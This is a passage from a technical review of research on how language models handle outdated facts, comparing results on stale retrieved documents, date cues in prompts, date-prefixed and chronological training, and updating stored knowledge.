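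Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the two passages, even though the dates were present in both orders. Llama-3.1-70B answered 90.1% correctly with the newer passage first and 75.1% with it last. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the opposite order, answering 42.1% correctly with the newer passage first and 70.0% with it last. Always putting the newest document first would therefore help Llama-3.1-70B but harm Qwen2.5-7B.

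Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could classify the passages as current or outdated. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.2% of questions correctly when it classified both passages correctly, compared with 24.7% when it classified both wrongly. Some questions may be harder both to classify and to answer, so this doesn't prove that better classification would improve the answers. When the model correctly marked the old passage as outdated but failed to mark the new one as current, it still gave a wrong answer 35.9% of the time.

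The results were worse when a search had found only an outdated passage. Models then often gave the old answer confidently, whereas they tended to respond that they had no answer when the search had found nothing useful.

### An outdated document on its own

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official advice or rules were reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In medicine, for example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. In law, US courts deferred to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

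Twelve models first answered questions about the medical cases from memory, without any documents. They scored 88 to 100% on reversals that were many years old, and from 61% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3) on recent ones. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from difficulty rather than age.

The main experiment put one outdated document in the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues say that the document *poisons* an answer if the model was right without it and is wrong with it, which excludes questions the model could not answer without the document. The table below gives the poisoning rates for two small models on medical questions, with two kinds of heading on the document. The instruction to follow the document told the model to prefer it over prior knowledge when the two conflicted.

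| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heading gives the year | 37.3% | 30.2% |
| Heading adds "most current" | 60.8% | 34.0% |
| Year, with instruction to follow | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| "Most current", with instruction to follow | 76.5% | 66.0% |

The first row is the best evidence of a failure. These models had the right answer in their weights, but about a third of the time they abandoned it when the prompt contained a document with an old year. The rates of 66% and above are harder to interpret because the prompt included an instruction to follow the document. System developers do write such instructions, though, since retrieval is usually meant to correct a model's memory.

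With the instruction to follow the document, rates ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and all four subjects. Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest rate (in software) and the highest (in medicine), so a larger model was not reliably safer. Ahmed and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from memory. An outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software, and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

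The researchers also replaced the outdated medical documents with up-to-date ones, keeping the instruction to follow them. Six open models then corrected between 97% and 100% of the answers they had got wrong from memory. The models can clearly use a document, but they used outdated ones almost as readily.

Recognising that a document might be outdated did not prevent errors either. Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, in a separate prompt, to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. It labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the document, it still gave wrong or unclear answers for 35 of 53 outdated recommendations on questions it could answer from memory.

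#### Changing only the date of the question

To study the role of dates more closely, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources say when the old rule stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document twice. In one prompt the stated date of the question fell before the rule expired, and in the other it fell afterwards. The model had to choose between the old answer and the new one. The measure is

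$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{expired}}$$

where $R_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of old answers while the rule was in force and $R_{\text{expired}}$ is the share after it had expired. A model that always chose correctly would score 1, and a model that ignored the date would score 0. In two further versions, the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

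| Model | Date only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When they had only the date to rely on, the two large models made the required switch in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. Once the prompt stated the expiry date, Qwen2.5-72B made all 50 switches in both formats, and Llama-3.1-70B made 47 in one and 50 in the other.

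Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply a clear rule about validity but rarely infer one from dates. The second half is a little unfair, because the date-only prompt gives a 2015 document and a 2024 question but nothing to show that the rule has expired. To switch, a model had to remember the reversal, and the 50 cases were not limited to reversals that each model knew. The low scores therefore combine missing knowledge with a failure to use it.

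#### Swapping the date inside the network

The researchers also examined how the date influences the answer inside the model. For each large model, they took 20 cases in which changing the question's date changed the preferred answer. They ran both prompts and copied the model's internal activations at the date from one run into the other. Then they measured how much this shifted the preference between the old and new answers, in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities, so this measure is the same preference margin as before.

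Copying the activations for the earlier date moved the margin towards the old answer by 23.08 in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Copying the activations at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved it by no more than 0.04. The large shifts are unsurprising because the researchers copied the activations at the first layer, where this has nearly the same effect as changing the date in the text. Changing the text moved the margin by 23.07 and 7.78.

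In Llama-3.1-70B, the date's effect on the final decision, measured at the last token of the prompt, was 1.21 at layer 31 and 5.86 at layer 39, the latter about three quarters of the total. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, produced most of the early effect. Ahmed and colleagues tested the same attention components on two other tasks, comparing ordinary dates and checking whether a number passed a threshold. In layer 39, these components accounted for 39% of the effect in the original task, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the number task. These models apparently handle an expiry date with components that compare quantities in general. That fits the behaviour in the table, since a stated expiry date turns the problem into a simple comparison.

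### Sorting documents by date before the model reads them

A retrieval system could try to remove outdated documents before they reach the model. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a search engine that held old and current versions of Wikipedia articles. Without any adjustment for age, the top five results included the current version for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Penalizing older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated version in the top five to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with the current version to 70.2%.

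Ahmed and colleagues combined similarity and date in a single score for each document:

$$s = 0.5 \times \text{similarity} + 0.5 \times \text{recency} + 0.1 \times \text{supersession}$$

Similarity compares the embeddings of the question and the document. Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the store gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The last term is 1 if the text explicitly says it replaces something, and 0 otherwise. Each case had one current and two outdated documents.

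With correct dates, this re-ranker reduced poisoning rates by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rates were still between 53% and 61%. One likely reason is that a few years' difference in date changes the score very little. In a store that covered 50 years, a document five years newer than its rival would gain only 0.05 points, which a small difference in wording could cancel out.

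The method also depends on correct dates. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the dates, three of the four comparisons improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse. When they supplied wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Three papers from the second half of 2026 include newer models, which do better but also make some unexpected errors.

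In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that each contained two versions of a Wikipedia page. Each version had the time an editor saved it and a collection date, the day somebody had supposedly downloaded it. The researchers swapped the two collection dates, which should not affect the answer. One pair of versions listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets in August 2024 and the Boston Bruins in July 2025. The researchers asked for his team on 16 July 2025, and the collection dates were 16 and 17 July.

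The right answer was the Bruins either way, because downloading an old page does not update it. But the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 points when the older version got the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%. Even with an instruction not to choose by collection date, accuracy fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points on a smaller set of pages. It fell by more than 90 points on invented records, which the models could not have remembered.

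Swapping collection dates had much less effect when they were far from the question's date. These models seem to often choose the answer beside a date close to the one in the question, regardless of what kind of date it is. Oh and colleagues caution that this is not an exact rule, because one of the five models responded to a matching date but not to one that was merely closer.

Their result also makes the earlier date swaps harder to interpret. In Chiang and Lee's test, the later date, April 2024, was also the closer one to "today", 30 April 2024. A model that merely matched nearby dates would have looked as if it preferred recent information. Such matching may explain some of the large effect of supplying today's date.

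The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better. They showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages and rarely switched to the older answer on the invented records. Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models can check that a document is still in force. The test used internet technical standards, whose publisher records which standard replaced which. A model saw an old and a new standard, with titles, dates and summaries but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. It then judged an answer that cited the old standard.

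The same citation of the old standard was wrong if the question was about a date after the replacement, and right if it was about a date before the new standard existed. The four main models accepted nearly all of the correct citations, so they were not rejecting documents just for being old. In a smaller, earlier trial, an open model with 32 billion parameters rejected almost every old citation, whatever date the question was about.

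The next table shows how many wrong citations each model caught, out of 24. In the last column, the prompt also included a line from an incomplete register, which listed the old standard as still in force.

| Model | Both documents | With the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The sample is small, but the drop also appeared when Shah and colleagues removed a different set of entries from the register. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the three larger models but also brought back some false alarms. An explicit statement about a document's status can evidently override what the model would have concluded from the documents themselves. This helped when Ahmed and colleagues stated the correct expiry date.

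In those false alarms, the newer standard amended an older one without replacing it. Whenever a model given only the two documents mistook such an amendment for a replacement, the titles were nearly identical. A matching title is a reasonable clue, because a later document with the same title often is a replacement, but it is not always right.

The task is harder in law because a rule can have many versions. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents from Bangladesh and tested nine recent models on them. With the right documents in the prompt, GPT-5.2 answered 86.6% correctly when the question named the document to use. It answered 75.3% correctly when it had to find the version in force on a given date, and 59.7% when it first had to work out that date from a phrase such as "three years later".

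Some questions began with a statement taken from the wrong version. No model got more than 27.6% of these right, even with the correct documents in the prompt. An answer with a wrong date usually received no credit, so these scores do not show exactly how often the models believed the false statement. But scores on the questions about a stated date were 52 to 75% under the same scoring, which suggests that the false statement lowered accuracy a lot.

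### Why a second document makes dates more useful

GPT-4-turbo changed its answer on more than three quarters of Chiang and Lee's questions when they swapped the dates of two documents. The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested changed their response in only 6 or 7 of 50 cases when the date of the question moved past a document's expiry. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Chiang and Lee provided two documents, the later of which contained the new answer, so a model only had to compare the two dates. Ahmed and colleagues provided one document, which contained neither the new answer nor any sign that one existed.

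Suppose the prompt contains only the May 2020 article about Petrie and gives the current date as April 2025. By the earlier calculation, there is about a 50% chance that she has left. If she has, her successor could be any of many people, so "Petrie" is still the best single name to give. The ideal answer would add that the information is five years old. A test that accepts only a single name cannot distinguish a model that accounts for the article's age from one that ignores it.

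To give that ideal answer, a model would have to consider how quickly such facts change. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested this in *When Facts Change: Temporal Knowledge Conflict Resolution in LLMs*, a different paper from the one by Nakshatri and colleagues with the same main title. They took 2,380 facts that had changed in 2025, such as which team an athlete played for, and a similar number of stable ones, such as birthplaces. Each prompt contained a single passage that conflicted with what a model would be expected to remember. The passage was true for changed facts and false for stable ones, so a model that considered how likely each fact was to change should have accepted the new team and rejected the false birthplace.

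The six reasoning models in the comparison gave the right answer for 52 to 83% of the changed facts, but repeated the false passage for 58 to 94% of the stable ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted 63.7% of the true updates and 57.8% of the false claims about stable facts such as birthplaces. Wallat and colleagues found that knowing the original answer made little difference, although many models knew fewer than half of the stable facts and it is reasonable to believe a passage when you don't know the answer.

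Adding today's date and the model's knowledge cutoff to the prompt raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on changed facts from 63.7% to 70.6%. Asking it to consider whether the answer was likely to change raised this to 74.5%. Neither helped with stable facts, where it followed the false passage about 57% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 responses about stable facts, its written reasoning discussed how changeable the fact was in 79% but used this to settle the conflict in only 3.5%.

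When an old document contradicts a model's memory, the model has two answers to choose from, as it does when two documents conflict. But the prompt gives a date for only one of them. To compare their dates, the model would also need a date for its own information, which depends on whether training stored one along with the fact.

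## How dates on training documents become part of stored facts

A model can link Joan Petrie with 2020 and Samir Haddad with 2025 only if the training text contains those years or some clue to them. Often it contains no year, even when the original web page had a date. Dhingra and colleagues took the dates for their news collection from the pages' addresses and HTML code, and developers usually keep neither. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way to prepare web data, which is to extract the plain text from the HTML and then filter it by language, repetition and quality. This removes any date stored only in the page's code, though a date printed under a headline may survive.

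*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that models treat all their training data as contemporaneous. This fairly describes how developers present the data, but a model could still learn to distinguish periods, because even undated text differs from one period to another. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports steady shifts in topics, grammar and document length in three large collections of web text. It also reports that a model does worse when trained on older text and tested on newer text than the other way around.

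Web snapshots contain many old pages, so the date a page was collected is a poor substitute for a missing publication date. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents that Cheng and colleagues found in the RedPajamas training data were versions from before 2023, often in several copies.

The number of copies seems to matter more than their age. The Pile, another training collection, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. The Pythia models, trained on the Pile, predicted the March 2020 versions clearly better than any others. When Cheng and colleagues tested Pythia models trained on the Pile without the repeats, the models predicted older versions best, and their preference was less sharp.

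### Labels in front of a document

Developers can put information about a document back into the training text by writing it at the start. For example, StepFun placed a short readable label before each training example for a Chinese model with 196 billion parameters. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on that model, mentions fields for content type (such as book, paper or web page), language, domain and source, but not for date.

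For about the first 3.8 trillion of 17.2 trillion training tokens, the model had to predict the label as well as the document. After that, StepFun kept the label in view but removed it from the loss. For a document $x$ with label $M$, the loss became

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid M, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The label is useful because it makes the following text easier to predict. A model that has read "paper" and "Chinese" can rule out many continuations before the document's first word. Developers could add a publication date to the label, which would make Haddad's name easier to predict in a document from 2025. But they would need to know that date, and for much of the web they know only when they collected the page.

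### Training with a date prefix

Dhingra and colleagues introduced this kind of training for dates in 2021. Their model, T5, learns by filling in a missing name or date $y$ in a text $x$. Ordinary training raises the probability $P(y \mid x)$. They added the time $t$, so that training raised

$$P(y \mid x, t)$$

Researchers have added a prefix such as "year: 2014" to the text of training documents. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019. With the prefix, the model can link each club to its year instead of splitting its probability between the two.

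The researchers tested the models on the training years, 2010 to 2018, and on 2019 and 2020. One test hid names and dates in news articles that the models had not seen. The other, TempLAMA, has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements built from Wikidata, about facts such as who coaches a team or employs a person. They used a few of these statements to teach the models the format, but none about the people and organisations in the test, so the models had to get the answers from the news or from their earlier training.

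The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap in words between a model's answer and the correct one. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years, no dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| All years, date prefix | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

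The date prefix raised both scores for the training years by only 1.5 points. This gain is especially small because the undated model apparently received no year with the test questions either, so it would have had to give the same answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" for every year. Most of the errors therefore probably have a cause other than missing dates, such as facts that neither model had learned.

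Larger models gained more from dates. On TempLAMA, the smallest model scored 20.5 with dates and 20.7 without them, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, scored 30.5 and 28.4. When the training news went back to 2004, the gain on news from 2010 to 2018 fell slightly, from 1.5 to 1.3 points. Dhingra and colleagues suggest that a model trained with dates should be larger when the news covers a longer period, because it has more facts to memorize.

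The prefix supplies a date that most of the text lacks, since only 2.1% of the sentences in the news collection mention the year the article appeared. But it can supply the wrong date. With the prefix "year: 2025", the Tarvold company history would teach the model to link Petrie with 2025 instead of 2020. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave better ways of dating individual sentences to future work.

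Training with dates also gave the model some information about how quickly facts change. The researchers took questions it had answered correctly for 2018, then moved the date in the prefix from 2019 towards 2029. Its confidence in the 2018 answer fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had not. But none of the models gave the new answer for a TempLAMA fact that changed after 2018.

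The prefix helped most when the researchers added new data. They continued training on a mixture of half 2019 examples and half examples from earlier years. After 10,000 steps, the dated model matched one they had retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The undated model also learned the 2019 facts, but it got worse on earlier years. Without dates, learning Haddad's name from a new article weakens what the model has learned about Petrie.

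### How much a year helps prediction

Dhingra and colleagues shuffled their articles, so their results don't show whether a model would learn to use dates if it were trained on the articles in chronological order. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested both shuffled and chronological order on the same facts. They invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 short biographical records for each, covering 2000 to 2024. Every record gave a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. Birthdays and birth cities never changed, universities and fields typically changed three times, and employers about ten times.

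Zhao and Zhu made six versions of the training data. In three, each person's records appeared in chronological order, and in the other three, all the records were shuffled. Within each group of three, one version had a prefix such as "In 2010," on every record, one had it on a random half of the records, and one had it on none. They trained models with 110, 350 and 682 million parameters from scratch on each version, going through the data five times.

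Zhao and Zhu then tested the dated models on questions such as where a person worked in 2005. The model trained on shuffled records did well on every year tested, even during its first pass through the data. The model trained in chronological order did well only on the years it had just trained on. On each pass, its accuracy on 2005 rose when training reached the records from around 2005, then fell as training continued. They call the shuffled model a *generalist* and the chronological one a *specialist*.

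Both models were trained on exactly the same dates. To explain the difference, Zhao and Zhu calculated how much knowing the year can lower the loss. Let $I$ be the fact (such as one person's employer), $Y$ the year, and $V$ the value (such as the employer's name). Let $Q$ be the frequencies within a window of consecutive training records.

A model that ignores the year assigns a probability $r(V \mid I)$ to each value. Its average loss in the window is

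$$\mathbb{E}[-\log r(V \mid I)] = H(V \mid I) + \mathbb{E}_I\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(V \mid I)\,\|\,r(V \mid I)\big)$$

Here $H(V \mid I)$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the value that remains once the fact is known. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the window. It is never negative and is zero when the two match, so the lowest possible loss without the year is $H(V \mid I)$. By the same argument, the lowest possible loss with the year is $H(V \mid I, Y)$.

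The value of the year is the difference between the two:

$$R = H(V \mid I) - H(V \mid I, Y) = \sum_{i,y,v} Q(i,y,v) \log_2 \frac{Q(v \mid i,y)}{Q(v \mid i)}$$

The sum is by definition the conditional mutual information between value and year, given the fact. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose someone works at company A for five years and at company B for the next five, with one record for each year. In a shuffled window that contains all ten records, a model that ignores the year can do no better than give each company a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A model that uses the year has no uncertainty, so the year provides 1 bit of information. In a chronological window that covers only the first five years, every record lists company A, so both models can predict the employer perfectly and the year provides 0 bits.

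A chronological window could also contain the move from A to B, but such windows are uncommon. In Zhao and Zhu's chronological data, about 99% of a person's consecutive records had the same values, compared with about 20% after shuffling. They calculated that the year provided at most 0.01 bits of information per record in a chronological window and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one.

The order of the records doesn't change a given model's total loss on the dataset, and a model that used the year well would have a lower total loss in either order. But training adjusts the weights a little at a time, based on the current records, and using the year barely lowers the loss on those records when they are in chronological order.

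The formula measures the incentive to use dates, but not whether a model learns to use them, so Zhao and Zhu also looked inside the two dated models. They copied activations between runs with different years, much as Ahmed and colleagues did with dates in prompts, using 115 questions about past years whose answers differed from those for 2024. The year strongly affected the shuffled model's answers from the first layer. Its effect in the chronological model built up slowly through the layers and stayed weaker, so that model processed the year but gave it little weight.

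For Tarvold Pumps, the formula gives the year a value of about 0.32 bits per article, if all seventeen articles have dates and fall within one window. This is well below 1 bit because a model that ignores the year and always answers Petrie is already right sixteen times out of seventeen. Training on the one later article therefore only weakly encourages the model to use dates for this fact. A model that has learned to use dates on thousands of other companies might still do so here, but Zhao and Zhu did not test a fact with only one recent record. Their data had about ten changes in 1,000 records, so each employer had around 90 records on average.

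### Why chronological training makes updates cheaper

Shuffling the training documents looks like the better choice for attaching dates to facts, but Zhao and Zhu found that chronological training had an advantage when they changed a fact afterwards. They trained a low-rank adapter on one sentence with a new value, such as a new employer, and counted the steps until the new value became more probable than the old one.

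The table shows the median number of steps needed to replace a value.

| Model size | Dates on records | Chronological | Shuffled | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | None | 51 | 88 | 42% |
| 110 million | All | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 350 million | None | 50 | 116 | 57% |
| 350 million | All | 55 | 90 | 39% |
| 682 million | None | 49 | 118 | 58% |
| 682 million | All | 54 | 87.5 | 38% |

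When half the records had dates, chronological training reduced the number of steps needed by 29% to 50%. Adding a fact about a person who was not in the training data took 29% to 54% fewer steps after chronological training. Across all these comparisons, the reduction ranged from 27% to 58%. It persisted when Zhao and Zhu changed the optimizer, the learning rate and the size of the adapter, or trained all the weights.

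For the dated models, the update sentence began with "In 2024," a year the training data already covered, so the new employer contradicted the data for that year. The update is closer to a correction than to a change like the handover at Tarvold, where the new article describes a later year.

To explain the savings, Zhao and Zhu derived a formula for the number of steps, which they call a step law:

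$$\hat N = \frac{D}{\eta A \lVert g_0 \rVert_1}$$

$D$ is the log-probability of the old value minus that of the new one before the update, which is the preference margin with its sign reversed. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of each training step. $g_0$ is the initial gradient, which lists how a small change in each adapter weight affects the loss for the new value. $\lVert g_0 \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

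The formula follows from the first step of the Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by about $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Moving a weight with gradient $g$ raises the log-probability of the new value by about $\eta \lvert g \rvert$, and moving all the weights together raises it by $\eta \lVert g_0 \rVert_1$. The log-probability of the old value hardly changes at first, because the old value starts with nearly all the probability that the two share. The gap between the two log-probabilities therefore shrinks by about $\eta \lVert g_0 \rVert_1$ on the first step.

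Later steps are faster on average, and the constant $A$ corrects for this. Zhao and Zhu estimated $A$ once, from half of the updates to the undated chronological models, and got 1.27.

Suppose a model prefers Petrie to Haddad by 2.77, as in the earlier example, and the learning rate is 0.00001. If the gradient sizes add up to 4,000, the formula predicts about 55 steps. If they add up to 2,000, it predicts about 109. (The gradient figures are invented.)

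Across the 18 combinations of model size and training data, the predicted and observed numbers of steps had a correlation of 0.91. According to the formula, the chronological version of the smallest undated models needed fewer steps because its initial gradient was 2.82 times as large as the shuffled version's. This more than offset its starting gap, which was 1.27 times as large and would otherwise have slowed updating.

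These two ratios imply that the chronological model should need about 45% as many steps as the shuffled one, but it needed 58%. One reason is that a single value of $A$ does not fit both kinds of model equally well. When Zhao and Zhu estimated $A$ separately for each model, they got 1.19 to 1.41 after chronological training and 1.42 to 1.67 after shuffled training. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate the difference. It also doesn't explain why chronological training makes the gradient larger.

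### Combining shuffled history with recent records in order

Dates in shuffled training data don't teach a model to prefer the latest answer when the question has no date. When Zhao and Zhu trained models on shuffled records, half of which had dates, the smallest model answered about 98% of dated questions correctly but gave the latest value for only 25% of undated ones.

They then trained this model further on records from its earlier training, mixing each person's recent records, undated and in chronological order, with older, dated records in shuffled order. Accuracy on undated questions rose to 93%, and accuracy on dated questions stayed at 98%. When they shuffled the same records, accuracy on undated questions was only 22%, so the improvement must come from the order. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to connect a question without a date to whichever value appeared last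 in training.

The same approach works from the start of training. Zhao and Zhu trained a model called Mix-C on records from before 2021, shuffled and with their dates kept, and on later records, left in chronological order with half of their dates removed. Mix-C did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. It needed 16 to 44% fewer update steps than a model trained on the same records fully shuffled, and its updates disturbed 5 to 57% fewer facts about other people.

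Updates that used less compute sometimes changed the models' answers about a person's past. Zhao and Zhu also applied four knowledge-editing methods to the two models. With ROME, editing the latest value of a changing fact about a person, such as their employer, altered about 80% of the dated answers about that person's past in both models. The other three methods altered 19 to 25% of these answers in the fully shuffled model and 14 to 16% in Mix-C.

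The researchers tested a similar mixture on Google's Gemma-2-9B, using 5,324 real facts that had changed between 2001 and 2023. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions about the present, and from 40% to 99% on dated questions about the past. These high scores are not surprising, because the training had covered the same facts in the same question format. On similar facts left out of the training, the model now got wrong about a quarter of the questions about past years that it had originally answered correctly.

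Fabre and colleagues tested chronological order at a more realistic scale. They trained models with 6 billion parameters on about 2.5 trillion tokens of text from web snapshots, either shuffled or in the order the snapshots were collected. They then asked about more than 7,000 changing facts, with the year in each question. The two models performed about equally well on general language tasks, but the chronological one had more up-to-date knowledge. The shuffled one did best on older facts, possibly because they appear more often on the web. More training on shuffled data did not fix this bias toward older facts, since checkpoints from different points in the run showed nearly the same pattern.

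The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of training order, because the shuffled data covered 2020 to 2024 while the chronological data covered 2018 to 2025. Pages from 2025 also contain information about 2024 and could have helped the final chronological model answer recent questions. Fabre and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each year, which allows comparisons without the 2025 data. Their snapshots also contain old pages, so even the chronological model was not trained on documents strictly in order of publication.

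### A separate model for each period

Another approach is to build time into the structure of the model. Dhingra and colleagues did a simple version of this with their nine yearly models. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six small models, or experts, on web text from successive two-year periods between 2013 and 2024. When a question concerns a particular year, the system excludes every expert from a later period and combines the predictions of the rest:

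$$P(\text{next token}) = \sum_k w_k P_k(\text{next token})$$

$P_k$ is the prediction of expert $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small extra network can set them based on the text.

Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose answers vary by year. The versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters, although each expert had only 480 million. Faro and colleagues also report up to 15% fewer errors in which the system chose an answer from the future. On general tests of language and knowledge, the best version averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model of the same design trained on all the data. Each expert had less data to learn from because the data was divided by period.

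The exclusion rule keeps out information collected after the year in question, but it does not remove outdated information. Faro and colleagues sorted pages by collection date, so the expert for 2023 and 2024 also learned from much older pages. For a question about the present, the rule excludes no experts, and the older ones can together outweigh the newest.

Suppose a system has three experts. Those for 2019–20 and 2021–22 each give Petrie a probability of 0.9 and Haddad 0, and the one for 2025–26 gives Haddad 0.9 and Petrie 0. A question about 2020 goes only to the oldest expert, which correctly names Petrie. A question about 2026 goes to all three, and averaging them with equal weights gives Petrie 0.6 and Haddad 0.3. The system would name Petrie even though its newest expert had learned the right answer, Haddad.

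## When the newer fact is stored but the older one is given

A single model can make the same mistake as that set of experts. It may name Joan Petrie when asked who runs Tarvold Pumps, even though its training data included the 2025 article about Samir Haddad. Training may never have stored the link between Haddad and the job, which is quite likely for a fact that appears in only one article. Or training may have stored that link, but more weakly than the link between Petrie and the job.

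If a model has already stored the newer fact, rewording the question may be enough to get it to give that fact. Otherwise, someone has to supply the fact through the prompt, further training or knowledge editing.

Accuracy on undated questions doesn't show whether a model lacks the newer fact or has stored it but gives the older one. Suppose two models both assign a higher probability to Petrie, the older answer, than to Haddad, the newer one, when the question has no date. Adding "As of March 2025," to the start of the question leaves the first model's probabilities unchanged but makes Haddad the more likely answer for the second. Both models get the undated question wrong, but only the second has shown any sign of having stored the newer fact.

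### Filtering out facts a model cannot recover

Hossain and colleagues tested for this difference with 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, dated between 2010 and 2024. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each outgoing holder had served at least 180 days, and the successor had taken over within about 60 days of the departure.

Four open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each scored the old and new names by average log-probability per token. Each model did this after an undated question, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and after a dated version that began with "As of" and a time during the new holder's term.

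A record then passed the filter for a given model if the new name scored at least −3 after the dated question, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. A passing record counted as a conflict if the old name scored higher without the date and the new name scored higher with it.

| Model | Old name ahead without a date, share of all records | Passed the filter, share of all records | Conflicts, share of records that passed |
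|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

The figures in the first column are close to 50%, roughly what a model that knew nothing about these offices might score by preferring the more common name. They are therefore weak evidence of a general preference for older facts. "New" also means the next officeholder, who is not always the current one. For example, one record covers France's change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, and both names are now out of date.

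The percentages in the last column are calculated only over records that passed the filter. Llama's 10.3% is 596 conflicts among about 5,780 such records. Llama scored the old name higher on about 4,720 of all the records, so conflicts make up roughly 13% of those cases. For the smallest Qwen model, the equivalent share is 2%. In most cases where the old name scored higher, this test gave no sign that the model had stored the newer fact.

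The filter is also fairly easy to pass, because the later tokens of a name are often predictable from the first. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, its average log-probability is about −2.4, which passes despite the improbable first token. Passing the filter shows that a name is plausible, but only the change in the preferred name suggests that the model links the new holder to the later date.

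### How often a date changes the answer

Hossain and colleagues counted a case as a conflict only if a dated question had produced the newer name. In a second test, they used a shorter prefix, just "In" and the date before the original question, and report that it produced the newer name in 61 to 81% of conflicts. The result therefore measures how often the effect persists when the wording changes.

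The effect on the full set of records was much smaller. The new name was ahead in about 46 to 47% of them without a date, and in 47.5 to 50.5% with the longer dated question. For Llama, adding the date switched 7.3% of all records from the old name to the new one and, judging by the totals, about 2.8% the other way. For the smallest Qwen model, these figures were 2.4% and about 1.9%. Some of the conflicts are therefore probably near-ties that any change to the question could have reversed.

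The researchers also tried instructing the models to give the current, most up-to-date fact. This recovered the newer name in 15 to 42% of conflicts, most often with the smallest Qwen model. The date prefix did better on all four models, and by a wide margin on the three larger ones, so the date itself probably matters. A prefix with a date from the old holder's term would be a stricter control.

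All of these tests compare only two names, so a positive preference margin does not guarantee that a user would see the newer one. When the models wrote freely after the date prefix, they gave the newer name for 1 to 15% of a held-out set of conflicts. Base models often continue such a question with a description instead of a name, for example that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the president.

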